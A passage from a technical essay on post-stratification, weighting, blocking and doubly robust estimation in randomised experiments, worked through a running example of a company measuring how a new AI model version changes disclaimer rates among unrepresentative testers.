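The theorem requires every stratum to have at least one unit in each arm, since otherwise the estimate is undefined. When this condition is met, the estimate is exactly unbiased and the formula holds for any sample size. A 95% interval also requires the estimate to be roughly normally distributed, which the theorem does not establish. Tian, Yang and Ding (2025) prove in *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* that the error of the normal approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, given a fixed number of strata and some limits on outliers and on differences in variance between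 strata.

### Gain and cost

Post-stratifying changes the variance in two opposing ways. For arms of equal size, the unadjusted variance minus the post-stratified variance is:

gain − cost

gain = (1/n) × (B₁² + B₀² + 2B₁₀)

cost = (1/n) × sum over strata of {(nₖ/n) × [(β₁ₖ − 1)S₁ₖ² + (β₀ₖ − 1)S₀ₖ²] + (n − nₖ)/(n(n − 1)) × (S₁ₖ² + S₀ₖ² + 2Cₖ)}

B₁² and B₀² are the variances between strata of the mean outcome under the new and old versions, and B₁₀ is the covariance between the two sets of stratum means. The gain is large when strata differ greatly in their average outcomes.

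Most of the added variance comes from strata that split unevenly between the two arms, because uneven splits give a few units a large influence on the result. The ratio of one arm's size to the other's averages more than 1 even when neither arm is favoured. For example, splits of 3–7 and 7–3 have ratios of 0.43 and 2.33, which average 1.38. In an illustration with 40 units in four equal strata, Miratrix and colleagues put the average ratio at about 1.21. The rest of the added variance would remain even if every split were even, but it is usually tiny.

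With a fixed number of strata, the variance that post-stratification removes shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the variance it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Post-stratifying on any covariate that predicts the outcome therefore lowers the overall variance if the experiment is large enough.

Suppose the company is estimating the SATE and the new version only adds disclaimers. In the first case, the bracket in Neyman's formula is 0.644, of which 0.410 comes from differences between newcomers and developers. Post-stratifying removes that 0.410 and adds about 0.001, which cuts the standard error from 2.5 to 1.5 points. In the second case, differences between the groups account for only 0.026 of 0.308, and the standard error falls from 1.75 to 1.68 points.

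Post-stratifying can reduce precision even when stratum means differ. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Supplementary Material for Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, construct an example with 40 units in four strata. The strata with the highest outcomes under control have the lowest outcomes under treatment, so B₁₀ is negative and cancels a little more than half of B₁² + B₀². Post-stratifying then adds more variance than it removes, for a net increase of 11%. When a stratum with high control outcomes is over-represented in the control group, the treatment group has too few of its units, whose treated outcomes are low. Both group means are therefore too high, and the errors partly cancel in the unadjusted difference. For the SATE with equal arms, a useful covariate must therefore predict the average of a unit's two potential outcomes.

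### Where the gain comes from

Post-stratification improves the estimate only when assignment leaves the arms unbalanced. If each arm of the company's test has 100 newcomers and 400 developers, post-stratification and weighting produce the same estimate. With the 110–90 split, post-stratification removes an error of 4.8 points in the first case and 1.2 points in the second.

*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* similarly describes stratification as reducing "ex-post" bias. The unadjusted estimate is unbiased for the SATE when averaged over all assignments, but it can be biased in a known direction given the assignment that actually occurred.

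Miratrix and colleagues illustrate this with PAC-Man, a randomised trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 1,013 critically ill patients. Patients with a low or moderate predicted risk of death were over-represented in the treated group by chance, as 278 received the catheter and 229 did not. The unadjusted estimate was a loss of 0.13 quality-adjusted life years. Post-stratifying into four risk groups changed it to a loss of 0.27 and cut the estimated variance by at least 12%. Using more groups helped little, cutting the estimated variance by 14% with ten groups and 15% with 50.

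They tested how much depended on the unlucky split by matching similar patients to build an artificial data set in which both potential outcomes were known. Post-stratifying reduced the variance by about 20% when averaged over all assignments, and reduced the mean squared error by 53% for a split as uneven as the real one.

The experimenter knows the split after assignment, so Miratrix and colleagues recommend replacing β₁ₖ and β₀ₖ with the actual ratios in each stratum when reporting the variance. For the company, a 110–90 split of newcomers raises the post-stratified standard error for the population effect only from 3.06 to 3.12 points.

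A test of a single version has no arms to balance. Suppose all 1,000 testers use the new version and the company wants its overall disclaimer rate. If the company estimates the population shares from the weights, the stratum totals cancel and the post-stratified rate equals the Hájek estimate. The same is true of paired runs. If the company knows the shares from its user records, it can also remove the error from recruiting too many or too few newcomers. This lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.3 points in the first case but leaves it at about 2.0 in the second.

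### From the sample to the population

For the PATE, the variance must also cover the draw of units from the population. Miratrix and colleagues first assume a large population and a sample that contains each stratum in its population share, fₖ:

Var(post-stratified) = (1/n) × sum over strata of fₖ × [(β₁ₖ + 1)S₁ₖ² + (β₀ₖ + 1)S₀ₖ²]

S₁ₖ² and S₀ₖ² are now variances over the stratum's whole population. The covariance Cₖ drops out, as Neyman's missing term does when the units are a random sample from a large population, so the experimenter can estimate every remaining term.

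The company's sample does not have the population's shares, so it needs another formula. Tian and colleagues give the variance of a stratified experiment for any fixed stratum weights. Using the known population shares as those weights, and taking the numbers in each arm as given, the variance from assignment is:

sum over strata of fₖ² × (S₁ₖ²/n₁ₖ + S₀ₖ²/n₀ₖ − Sₑₖ²/nₖ)

Here Sₑₖ² is the variance of individual effects within the stratum. If the company's newcomers are a random sample of all newcomers, and its developers a random sample of all developers, the sampling step adds fₖ² × Sₑₖ²/nₖ for each stratum. That cancels the last term and leaves:

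Var(post-stratified) = sum over strata of fₖ² × (S₁ₖ²/n₁ₖ + S₀ₖ²/n₀ₖ)

When half of each stratum gets each version, this equals (2/n) × the sum of fₖwₖ(S₁ₖ² + S₀ₖ²), where wₖ is the population share divided by the sample share. As in the previous section, the weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for newcomers and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for developers. The only difference from the double-Hájek variance is that this one uses each outcome's deviation from its stratum's mean instead of the population mean.

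In the first case, the calculation is as follows:

- Among newcomers, the outcome variances are 0.09 under the new version and 0.16 under the old. They contribute 0.6 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.45.
- Among developers, both variances are 0.0475. They contribute 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.019.
- The variance is 2 × 0.469/1,000 = 0.00094, so the standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the double-Hájek estimator.

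The double-Hájek estimator would need about 2,000 testers to match this. In the second case, the newcomers' variances are 0.21 and 0.16, and the standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 3.8. Differences between the two groups account for half of the double-Hájek variance in the first case and 4% in the second. If the company does not know the shares, estimating them from the weights makes almost no difference to either figure.

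The post-stratified formula still contains the weights. Post-stratifying removes variation between strata, but the company still has only 200 newcomers to represent 60% of its users. The table shows the combined effect of recruitment and post-stratification, with 1,000 testers in each row.

| Approach | Standard error, first case | Standard error, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 4.3 | 3.8 |
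| Post-stratification | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Recruitment in population proportions | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Recruitment in population proportions and post-stratification | 1.9 | 2.3 |

In the first case, post-stratifying helps about as much as finding three times as many newcomers, but in the second, only better recruitment helps much.

The derivation assumes that the sampled newcomers are typical of all newcomers. If newcomers who volunteer for tests respond differently from those who don't, the difference won't show up in the population shares, even if the shares are correct. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Treatment Allocations Accounting for Population Differences*, study the same weighting problem in clinical trials, with known subgroup shares from a census or disease registry. They explicitly define the quantity they estimate as the average of the trial population's subgroup effects, weighted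 by each subgroup's share of the target population.

Zhang and colleagues also ask how many people in each stratum should receive each treatment. For an average effect, the most efficient allocation makes each group's size proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes within the stratum. This allocation does not depend on the target population. In the first case, it would give the new version to 43% of newcomers. It would lower the standard error by less than 0.1 points compared with an equal split, so the company would lose very little precision by splitting equally.

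### Conditions

Some of these conditions protect against bias, and others determine whether post-stratifying improves precision.

- **The strata come before the treatment.** If the company grouped users by how often they contacted the assistant during the test, the new version might itself move people between groups, and the comparison within a group would no longer be between similar users.
- **The covariate predicts outcomes.** Otherwise there is a cost and no gain.
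- **There are few strata, each with several units in both arms.** A stratum with nobody in one arm has no estimated effect, and a stratum with one person in an arm depends on that person.
- **Assignment is symmetric.** Within a stratum, every way of choosing a given number of units for the new version must be equally likely, and the choice in one stratum must be independent of the choice in another once those numbers are known. Coin tosses, complete randomisation and randomisation within strata all qualify. Assigning whole groups of people together generally does not. That is a common design: *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* cites a survey of leading economics journals in which over 75% of randomised experiments used it.
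- **There is no interference between units.**
- **The weights or shares are correct.** This applies only to the population effect. If newcomers are really 50% of users, an analyst who uses 60% will report 6 points when the truth is 5. A wrong share does more damage to a single rate: in the first case, the new version's rate would be off by 8.5 points.

### Too many strata

Post-stratifying on a covariate that does not predict the outcome can increase the variance of the estimate. Miratrix and colleagues simulated experiments in which they split an irrelevant continuous covariate into n/10 strata of about ten units each. The post-stratified variance was about 15% higher than the unadjusted variance at every sample size. A larger sample does not help if the number of strata grows in proportion, because the strata stay the same size.

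In their supplement, they vary the number of strata in an experiment with 200 units, half of them treated. The covariate is related to the outcome in one version, and in the other they shuffle it to remove that relationship. The table also includes blocking, in which the experimenter randomises within strata. Each figure is the change in variance relative to no adjustment.

| Number of strata | Useful covariate, post-stratified | Useful covariate, blocked | Irrelevant covariate, post-stratified | Irrelevant covariate, blocked |
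|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −21% | −21% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | −28% | −30% | +2% | 0% |
| 10 | −25% | −29% | +7% | +2% |
| 20 | −20% | −30% | +17% | +3% |
| 25 | −18% | −30% | +23% | +4% |

Five strata worked best for the useful covariate, and the loss was only 2% when the covariate was irrelevant. The best number depends on the data, but two strata captured most of the gain. With 25 strata of eight units each, there was a 16% chance that at least one stratum would have no units in one arm.

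### Blocking

An experimenter can prevent imbalance in advance by blocking. The company would first sort its testers into newcomers and developers, then give the new version to exactly half of each group. The estimator is the same, but the number of testers from each group in each arm no longer varies, so β₁ₖ and β₀ₖ are both 1.

Miratrix and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of strata and the same proportion treated in each, the difference between the variances of post-stratification and blocking shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The variances themselves shrink only in proportion to 1/n, so in a large experiment with few strata the choice between the methods hardly matters. The table shows that it matters more with many small strata. Blocking can slightly raise the variance for the SATE, but it never raises the variance for the PATE when each stratum's share of the sample matches its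 share of the population.

Blocking is not always possible. Patients enter many medical trials one at a time, as users do in a live product test, so the experimenter cannot sort them into blocks in advance. Post-stratification can still be used in these cases because it needs only a record of each unit's stratum.

An experimenter can apply the same idea to sampling. *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments* (2026) describes a design that draws a set number of units from each stratum of the population and then randomises within strata. In the common "proportionate" form, each stratum makes up the same share of the sample as of the population. The company would sample 600 newcomers and 400 developers, and assign half of each group to each version. The last row of the running example's table shows the standard errors for this design.

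### Regression adjustment

Many researchers adjust for covariates with linear regression. They regress the outcome on an indicator for treatment and on the covariates, and read the effect from the treatment coefficient. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, evaluated this practice under Neyman's model and found three problems:

- The adjusted estimate can have a higher variance than the unadjusted one, even in large samples.
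- The usual standard error can be wrong, even in large samples.
- The adjusted estimate has a bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

One of his examples compares two treatments in an experiment with three. The true variance of the adjusted estimate is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n. When he makes outcomes under the third treatment less variable, the true variance stays at 6/n, but the formula gives 5/n, which is too small.

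Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, showed that the first two problems have simple remedies. The regression should include interactions between the treatment and each covariate, so that the covariate's relationship with the outcome can differ between arms. In large samples, this regression is at least as precise as no adjustment, even if the true relationships are not linear. The robust standard error is then either accurate or too large. Freedman had already shown that, with only two arms of equal size, the regression without interactions does not reduce precision in large samples. Lin explains that it adjusts one arm's mean too little and the other's too much, and the two errors cancel.

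When the covariates are indicators for strata, Lin's regression is post-stratification. The analyst subtracts a reference value from the stratum indicator before forming the interaction, and that value determines which effect the treatment coefficient estimates. In the running example, the coefficient estimates the 2-point SATE if the analyst subtracts the sample's share of newcomers, 0.2, and the 6-point PATE if the analyst subtracts the population's share, 0.6.

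Lin's theorem is consistent with the 15% loss from n/10 strata, because the theorem keeps the number of covariates constant as the sample grows, whereas the number of strata in that simulation grows with the sample. The theorem's large-sample guarantee is of little use to an analyst with eight units in each stratum.

On the third problem, post-stratification is exactly unbiased for the SATE when every stratum has units in both arms, whereas regression on a continuous covariate is not. *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021) derives formulas that remove the regression estimate's bias, with or without interactions, and proves that the correction does not change the estimate's large-sample distribution.

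### Two meanings of "conservative"

When the target is the SATE, post-stratification has a conservative variance estimate, meaning one that errs upward and so tends to make intervals too wide. The covariance Cₖ cannot be determined from the data, so Miratrix and colleagues suggest assuming the highest value it could take.

In the first case, the conventional calculation gives the company a standard error of about 1.6 points for the SATE. The true figure is 1.5 if the new version only adds disclaimers and 1.1 if it reshuffles them as described earlier. Without post-stratification, the estimate was 2.6 and the true figures were 2.5 and 2.3, respectively. Post-stratifying removes variance that the company can estimate and leaves the part it cannot, so the conventional calculation overstates the standard error by a larger proportion.

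*Worth Weighting?* calls post-stratifying on the weights, or on covariates that strongly predict the outcome, a conservative choice because it is "unlikely to do harm" and may help considerably in some settings. "Conservative" here describes the choice of estimator and does not mean that the reported standard errors are too large.

A post-stratified interval for the population effect has no built-in safety margin from Neyman's missing term, because that term cancels when the population is large. If the interval is too narrow because the weights are wrong, nothing in the method compensates.

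The claim that post-stratifying is unlikely to do harm is reasonable for a handful of moderately sized strata, where the loss from an irrelevant covariate is a few per cent at most, but it is too strong as a general rule, given the losses with 20 or 25 strata. Post-stratifying may also bring little benefit. In the paper's own YouGov survey experiments, post-stratifying on the weights made almost no difference.

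### Simulations A, B and C

The paper's evidence for large benefits comes from three simulations, each using populations of 10,000 units. The analysts sort the sampled units by weight and divide them into seven strata of equal total weight. Because the cut-points change from sample to sample, a formula for the population variance is hard to derive, so they use the bootstrap. This method re-estimates the effect on many samples drawn with replacement from the original sample and measures how much the estimates vary.

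In Simulation A, described in the previous section, outcomes and effects are strongly related to the weights. In Simulation B, every unit has an effect of 30. The table gives the results for 10,000 samples of 500. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true effect.

| Simulation and estimator | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unweighted | 7.78 | 3.14 | 8.39 | 30% |
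| A, double-Hájek | 0.03 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 95% |
| A, post-stratified | 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 95% |
| B, unweighted | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 95% |
| B, double-Hájek | 0.03 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 95% |
| B, post-stratified | 0.02 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 95% |

In Simulation A, weighting loses precision, but post-stratifying brings the standard error below even that of the unweighted estimate. The bootstrap standard error averages 2.69, close to the true 2.67, so the intervals are accurate and not conservative.

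Simulation B has no selection bias to correct, and the unweighted estimate is best. The tiny gain from post-stratifying is harder to explain. Miratrix and colleagues write that untreated outcomes have the same relationship to the weights as in Simulation A. If so, the strata should still predict outcomes, and the variance formula implies a substantial gain whether or not effects are constant. But the fall from 3.35 to 3.32 is what the formula would give if the strata predicted almost nothing. Simulation B is therefore good evidence that using seven strata does little harm, but it doesn't reliably show how much post-stratifying helps when effects are constant.

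Simulation C varies the strength of the relationship between weights and outcomes, from none to the level in Simulation A, with 20 populations at each level. The double-Hájek and post-stratified estimates are nearly unbiased at every level. When the relationship is weak, their standard errors are about the same. As it strengthens, the double-Hájek standard error stays flat while the post-stratified one falls, eventually becoming the lowest of the three estimates' standard errors. The unweighted estimate becomes steadily more biased, and it has the largest overall error once the correlation that controls the relationship reaches about 0.2.

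Simulation A is nearly the best case for the method because outcomes follow the weights almost exactly. When the weights do not predict outcomes, Miratrix and colleagues recommend post-stratifying on known covariates that predict them.

### Choosing the strata

Post-stratification, unlike blocking, lets an analyst choose the strata after seeing the results. Someone who tries several sets of strata and reports the most striking estimate will find effects that are not there, and none of the variance formulas account for the search. Analysts can prevent this by writing down the strata before the test begins. "Student", the statistician William Gosset, complained in 1923 that correcting figures after an experiment "savors of cooking". Lin, who defends regression adjustment, considers the danger of such searches and the greater transparency of unadjusted results the best arguments against adjustment.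 Miratrix and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of clinical trial articles used adjustment, and note that many chose their covariates badly.

A company with many covariates cannot cross them all without leaving too few testers in each stratum. Five covariates with three levels each make 243 strata, or about four testers per stratum in a test of 1,000. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Treatment Effect Estimation with Out-of-Bag Post-Stratification*, describe a method from Google that combines the covariates into one score. They fit a regression to the control arm, use it to predict every unit's outcome under control, and form strata from ranges of the prediction.

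This breaks the rule that strata should be fixed before outcomes are known, because control-arm outcomes help define them. To limit the problem, Kim and colleagues repeatedly split the data, set the stratum boundaries on one part and estimate the effect on the other, then average the results. They calculate the standard error from the spread of the estimates across splits, so it reflects uncertainty about the boundaries. In a simulation where the covariates were unrelated to the outcome, the method's standard error was 0.044, the same as with no adjustment, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

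The best strata depend on the behaviour the company is measuring. Experience predicts disclaimers well in the first case, but it might predict poorly who gets a wrong answer. The company has to recruit a single sample for all the behaviours it tests, but it can choose different strata for each one.

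## The case for reporting the unweighted sample effect

An evaluator can also leave out the weights and report the plain difference between the two arms. Random assignment makes that difference a sound estimate of the SATE, whatever the inclusion probabilities were, known or not. Weighting usually reduces precision, and the bias it removes may be small. Miratrix and colleagues therefore conclude that when a good survey firm supplies a broadly representative sample, the unweighted effect is enough for most purposes.

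*Developing Standards for Post-Hoc Weighting in Population-Based Survey Experiments*, a review of experiments in three major journals from 2000 to 2015, adds two objections to weights. Weights rest on untestable assumptions about who enters the sample and how effects vary, and they give researchers one more choice that could skew a result. Leaving them out avoids those assumptions only if readers apply the result to the testers alone. Anyone who applies it to all users assumes that the bias from doing so is small.

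### The bias as a covariance

The formula used earlier for that bias has a short derivation. Let Sᵢ be 1 if unit i enters the sample and 0 otherwise, with a fixed sample size n and a population of N units. Then:

SATE = (1/n) × sum over the population of SᵢΔᵢ

Over repeated samples Sᵢ averages πᵢ, so the expected SATE is (1/n) × the sum of πᵢΔᵢ. The inclusion probabilities add up to n, which means that n = Nπ̄. Substituting this gives:

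expected SATE = population average of (πᵢ/π̄) × Δᵢ

Subtracting the PATE, the population average of Δᵢ, from the expected unweighted sample effect leaves the population average of (πᵢ/π̄ − 1) × Δᵢ. Because πᵢ/π̄ averages 1, this average is the covariance between relative inclusion probability and individual effect. Random assignment adds no bias, and a random sample size adds only negligible bias.

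In the running example, this is the −4 points calculated earlier. With two groups, the formula reduces to the error in one group's share times the difference between the groups' effects: (0.2 − 0.6) × 10 = −4.

A weak correlation between individual effects and relative inclusion probability can produce a bias this large. If the new version only adds disclaimers, the individual effect is 1 for 6% of users and 0 for everyone else. The correlation is then only −0.21, because most of the variation in effects is within groups, but the unweighted estimate is still two thirds smaller than the population effect.

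### The YouGov experiments

Miratrix and colleagues looked for such biases in seven surveys they had run over five years through YouGov, an online polling firm. The surveys tested, for example, how people reacted to campaign advertisements, or to news reports in which the researchers varied a candidate's party. They contained 18 random assignments, some with several outcomes, which made 46 pairs of assignment and outcome. The researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, giving 92 experiments with 145 to 504 people in each. YouGov's weights averaged 1 and ranged from near 0 to about 8.

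Weighting increased standard errors by 32.1% on average, equivalent to discarding about 43% of respondents. The unweighted effect was statistically significant in 65 experiments and the double-Hájek estimate in 52.

To see whether weighting reduced bias in return for this loss of precision, the researchers divided the gap between the weighted and unweighted estimates in each experiment by its standard error. If weighting made no difference beyond chance, these ratios should follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0. Their mean was −0.115, and the distribution fitted well. A joint test for any true gaps gave a p-value above 0.99, and the researchers found no individual experiments with a true gap when they searched for them. The conclusion also held when they kept only one outcome per assignment, which left 36 experiments. Of these, 28 had significant unweighted effects and 25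 had significant weighted ones.

Post-stratifying did not recover the lost precision. Using the weights to form strata raised the standard error by 0.6% on average. When the researchers recombined the two parties and post-stratified by party, the standard error fell by 1.4%. This is probably because the weights barely predicted the outcomes, with no correlation above 0.23 in absolute value. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variance, so removing that variance would cut the standard error by less than 3%.

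That low correlation explains why precision did not improve, but it is weak evidence that there was no bias. In the second case of the running example, the correlation between weight and outcome in the expected sample is about 0.28, not far above YouGov's maximum, and the unweighted effect is still 4 points too low.

### What an undetected gap can hide

The gap between a weighted and an unweighted estimate is noisy. In the first case of the running example, with 1,000 testers, the true gap is 4 points and the standard error of its estimate is 2.3, so the company would find a significant gap only about 40% of the time. With 300 testers, a size within YouGov's range, it would find one 16% of the time. A single experiment that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

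The 92 experiments are more informative together. If they had been independent and each had a real gap as large, relative to its standard error, as the company's would be with 300 testers, the joint test would almost certainly have detected the gaps. But many of the experiments shared respondents, and the p-value above 0.99 means that the estimated gaps varied even less than chance would normally produce. Large gaps were probably not common in these surveys, but the evidence doesn't rule out small ones or a few large ones.

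It is also hard to extend the finding to AI tests, for three reasons.

- **YouGov's samples were already close to the population.** The firm recruits and keeps a large panel, then selects respondents to match the population. The company in the running example recruits through channels that developers use. Miratrix and colleagues themselves consider population claims from convenience samples "rather tenuous".
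- **The analysis held party fixed.** The researchers split the sample by party because effects in such studies usually differ greatly between Democrats and Republicans. That removes one of the likeliest sources of a gap. If the company compared weighted and unweighted effects separately among newcomers and among developers, it would find no gap either.
- **The weights may be incomplete.** If volunteers respond differently from other people in a way that no recorded covariate captures, both estimates are wrong by a similar amount and the gap between them stays small.

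Results from other fields show how far a single convenient sample can mislead. Huang, Egami and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Population Outcomes to Improve the Generalization of Experimental Results*, reanalysed a US job-training programme tested at 16 sites. Among adult women, the programme raised earnings by $1,240 on average, but site estimates ranged from a loss of $5,210 in Butte, Montana, to a gain of $3,030 in Providence, Rhode Island. A policymaker who had run the experiment at only one of these two sites might have concluded that the programme worked or that it did not, depending on the site. Some of this spread is noise, because Butte had few participants. Weighting would correct the rest only as far as recorded characteristics explain why the sites differ.

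### Total error

Even a biased estimate can be the better one if it is precise enough. The usual way to combine the two kinds of error is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For a test with n users, half on each version, the first case gives:

unweighted: 0.04² + 0.663/n

double-Hájek: 1.863/n

The two errors are equal when n = (1.863 − 0.663)/0.04² = 750. Below about 750 users, the unweighted estimate is closer to the population effect on average, despite its 4-point bias. Above that, the weighted estimate is closer, and its advantage grows with n because the unweighted estimate's bias does not shrink. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in points.

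| Users in the test | Unweighted | Double-Hájek | Post-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 750 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues write that weighted estimators "often increase the mean squared error", but they cite Miratrix and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence. The table suggests that the claim depends on how many users are tested and which estimator is compared with the unweighted one. In the first case, the post-stratified estimate has a lower mean squared error than the unweighted one once there are roughly 200 users. In the second case, where experience predicts disclaimers less well, post-stratification needs about 650 users and the double-Hájek estimator about 690.

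The crossover point is very sensitive to the bias because the formula divides by the bias squared. If the new version raised newcomers' disclaimer rate by 5 points instead of 10, the bias would be 2 points and the double-Hájek estimator would need about 3,200 users to outperform the unweighted estimate. If everyone had the same effect, as in Simulation B, the unweighted estimate would be better at any sample size.

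A company does not know the bias, so it cannot be sure which side of the crossover it is on. It can check by comparing the weighted and unweighted estimates, but with 750 users it would detect the 4-point gap only about a third of the time.

None of this justifies leaving a single rate unweighted. The new version's unweighted disclaimer rate is 34 points too low, so weighting is worthwhile with about three or more testers.

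### Detect first, then generalise

Miratrix and colleagues recommend first testing for an effect with the whole unweighted sample, which they say will generally be the most powerful approach. If there is evidence of an effect, the researcher then uses weights to estimate its size in the population and compares the two results. If they differ, the researcher looks for covariates that explain why effects vary and questions the weights.

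The logic of the first stage is sound, because a significant effect in the sample shows, even without weights, that the treatment changes outcomes for at least some people. Whether the unweighted test is the most powerful depends on which people the treatment affects. Weighting increases power if it increases the estimated effect by a larger factor than it increases the standard error. In the YouGov experiments, the estimated effect would have had to grow by more than about a third for the weighted test to be more powerful. In the running example, weighting triples the estimated effect and raises the standard error by two thirds, so the weighted test has more power.

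The next table shows how likely the company is to get a result significant at the 5% level in the first case if it recruits 1,000 testers in the usual proportions.

| Analysis | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, all testers | 2 points | 2.6 | 12% |
| Double-Hájek, all testers | 6 points | 4.3 | 28% |
| Post-stratified, all testers | 6 points | 3.1 | 50% |
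| Unweighted, the 200 newcomers only | 10 points | 5.0 | 52% |

The unweighted test of everyone is the worst of the four because it includes 800 developers for whom there is no effect, which dilutes the result. A company that followed the two-stage advice would usually stop after the first stage, before applying the weights. The advice works best when the over-represented group responds at least as strongly as everyone else.

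Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, reach a related result about whom to recruit. They model a small pilot trial and a larger follow-up, each followed by a significance test, and then a decision to adopt the treatment. The aim is to maximise the expected improvement in the target population. They prove that when the pilot's budget is small enough, it is best to spend all of it on a single subgroup, and that the best design approaches a representative sample as the budget grows.

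The reason is similar to the one for the crossover in total error. In a small pilot, noise is the main obstacle to passing the test, so the sample should give as clear a signal as possible. In a very large pilot, noise hardly matters, and the remaining mistakes come from treatments whose effects have opposite signs in the sample and the population.

Under fairly general assumptions about the designer's prior beliefs, the best subgroup for a small pilot combines a large expected effect, an effect that predicts the effect in the whole population, and a low recruitment cost. If the designer expects effects to be much the same everywhere, the best choice is the cheapest convenience sample. If the company suspects that disclaimers are mainly a problem for newcomers, it should test newcomers. With 1,000 of them, it would detect the effect over 99% of the time.

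Li and colleagues study recruitment, not weighting, and they assume that every successful pilot is followed by a large, representative study, which catches treatments that looked good only in the pilot's subgroup. Their result therefore supports detecting first to choose what to study further, but not releasing a new version based on an unweighted pilot.

Using the same testers for both stages also exaggerates the weighted estimate in tests that pass the first stage. In the first case, the unweighted estimate has a true average of 2 points but is significantly positive only if it exceeds about 5. It therefore passes only when chance has raised it, and the same chance raises the weighted estimate. Among the tests that pass, the double-Hájek estimate averages about 12 points, twice the population effect. Miratrix and colleagues suggest committing to a procedure in advance or splitting the sample.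 Splitting the sample or drawing a fresh one removes the exaggeration, but committing in advance does not.

### Groups that prefer different models

The unweighted effect can be biased only if effects vary between people. Recent comparisons of AI models bear on whether they do.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK for the HUMAINE project. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models and chose the better one or declared a tie. They then used a statistical model to rank 28 AI models for each demographic group. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over,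 while in the UK it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, look for pairs of models where groups disagree about which is better. They report substantial disagreement in HUMAINE between ethnic groups and between political groups. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they group users by prompt language and calculate each pair's reversal rate, the chance that two randomly chosen groups prefer opposite models. The rate is 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs.

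These rates sound more dramatic than they are because they depend on how many votes came from the languages favouring each model, not on how strongly those languages disagreed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, the most disputed pair, English prompts favoured Opus and supplied 54 of the 86 votes, while Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts favoured Gemini and supplied 32. Those counts alone give the reported rate of 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) = 46.7%, and the maximum possible rate is 50%.

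The counts are also small. Only five of the 86 votes came from Chinese prompts. If every language group liked two models equally, English would still differ from all the other groups by chance about one time in eight, and the analysis covers 253 pairs. Counts are small in the ethnic comparison too, where the smallest group cast 1,392 votes on 105 pairs, or about 13 per pair. If 60% of a group really preferred one model, most of its 13 votes would still favour the other model 23% of the time.

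Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence by testing on votes they had set aside. They compute a "maximal lottery", a set of probabilities for choosing among models such that the chosen model does not lose on average to any rival. They then adjust the probabilities to protect the group that the lottery serves worst. This raised the worst-served group's win rate on the unseen votes, both for ethnic groups in HUMAINE and for languages in LMArena, which would be surprising if the groups' preferences differed only by chance. Part of the gain may arise because the adjusted lottery also fits the noise in the original votes less closely.

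A user's vote between two models that answered the same messages is a paired comparison, so it is closer to an individual effect than a rating of one model is. If a vote for the new model counts as +1 and a vote for the old one as −1, the average over users is a population effect on preference. If that average differs between groups, group membership is an effect modifier, and the unweighted result depends on who was recruited. Evidence of such differences weakens any general assumption that effects in AI tests are the same for everyone.

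It does not show how large the resulting bias would be. Suppose one group's average score is 0.2 higher than everyone else's. If the group's share of the test is 10 percentage points too high, the unweighted average is 0.02 too high, and if its share is right, there is no bias. Preferences between models from different developers also do not show whether a new version of one assistant adds more disclaimers for some groups than for others. To find out, the company would have to compare the two versions within each group.

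## The case for combining weights with a model of the outcome

Weighting relies on correct inclusion probabilities, and predicting outcomes relies on a correct model of the outcome. A company that tests its assistant on volunteers has to estimate both and can't be sure of either, so some analysts won't rely on only one. Doubly robust estimation draws on both the "likelihood-oriented" and "weighting-based" schools of statisticians, a distinction that Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) repeat in *Comment*.

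### The doubly robust estimator

The analyst fits a model m̂(x) that predicts the outcome of a unit with covariates x, and averages its predictions over the target population. The weighted sample then shows how far off the predictions are:

doubly robust estimate = (population average of m̂(xᵢ)) + (sum of ŵᵢ × (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) over the sample) / E[n]

Here ŵᵢ is the weight the analyst uses, which may differ from the correct weight wᵢ = π̄/πᵢ. Unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, so the correction averages, over repeated samples, to the population average of (ŵᵢ/wᵢ) × (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)). The correction it should make is the population average of yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ). Subtracting one from the other gives:

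bias = population average of (ŵᵢ/wᵢ − 1) × (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ))

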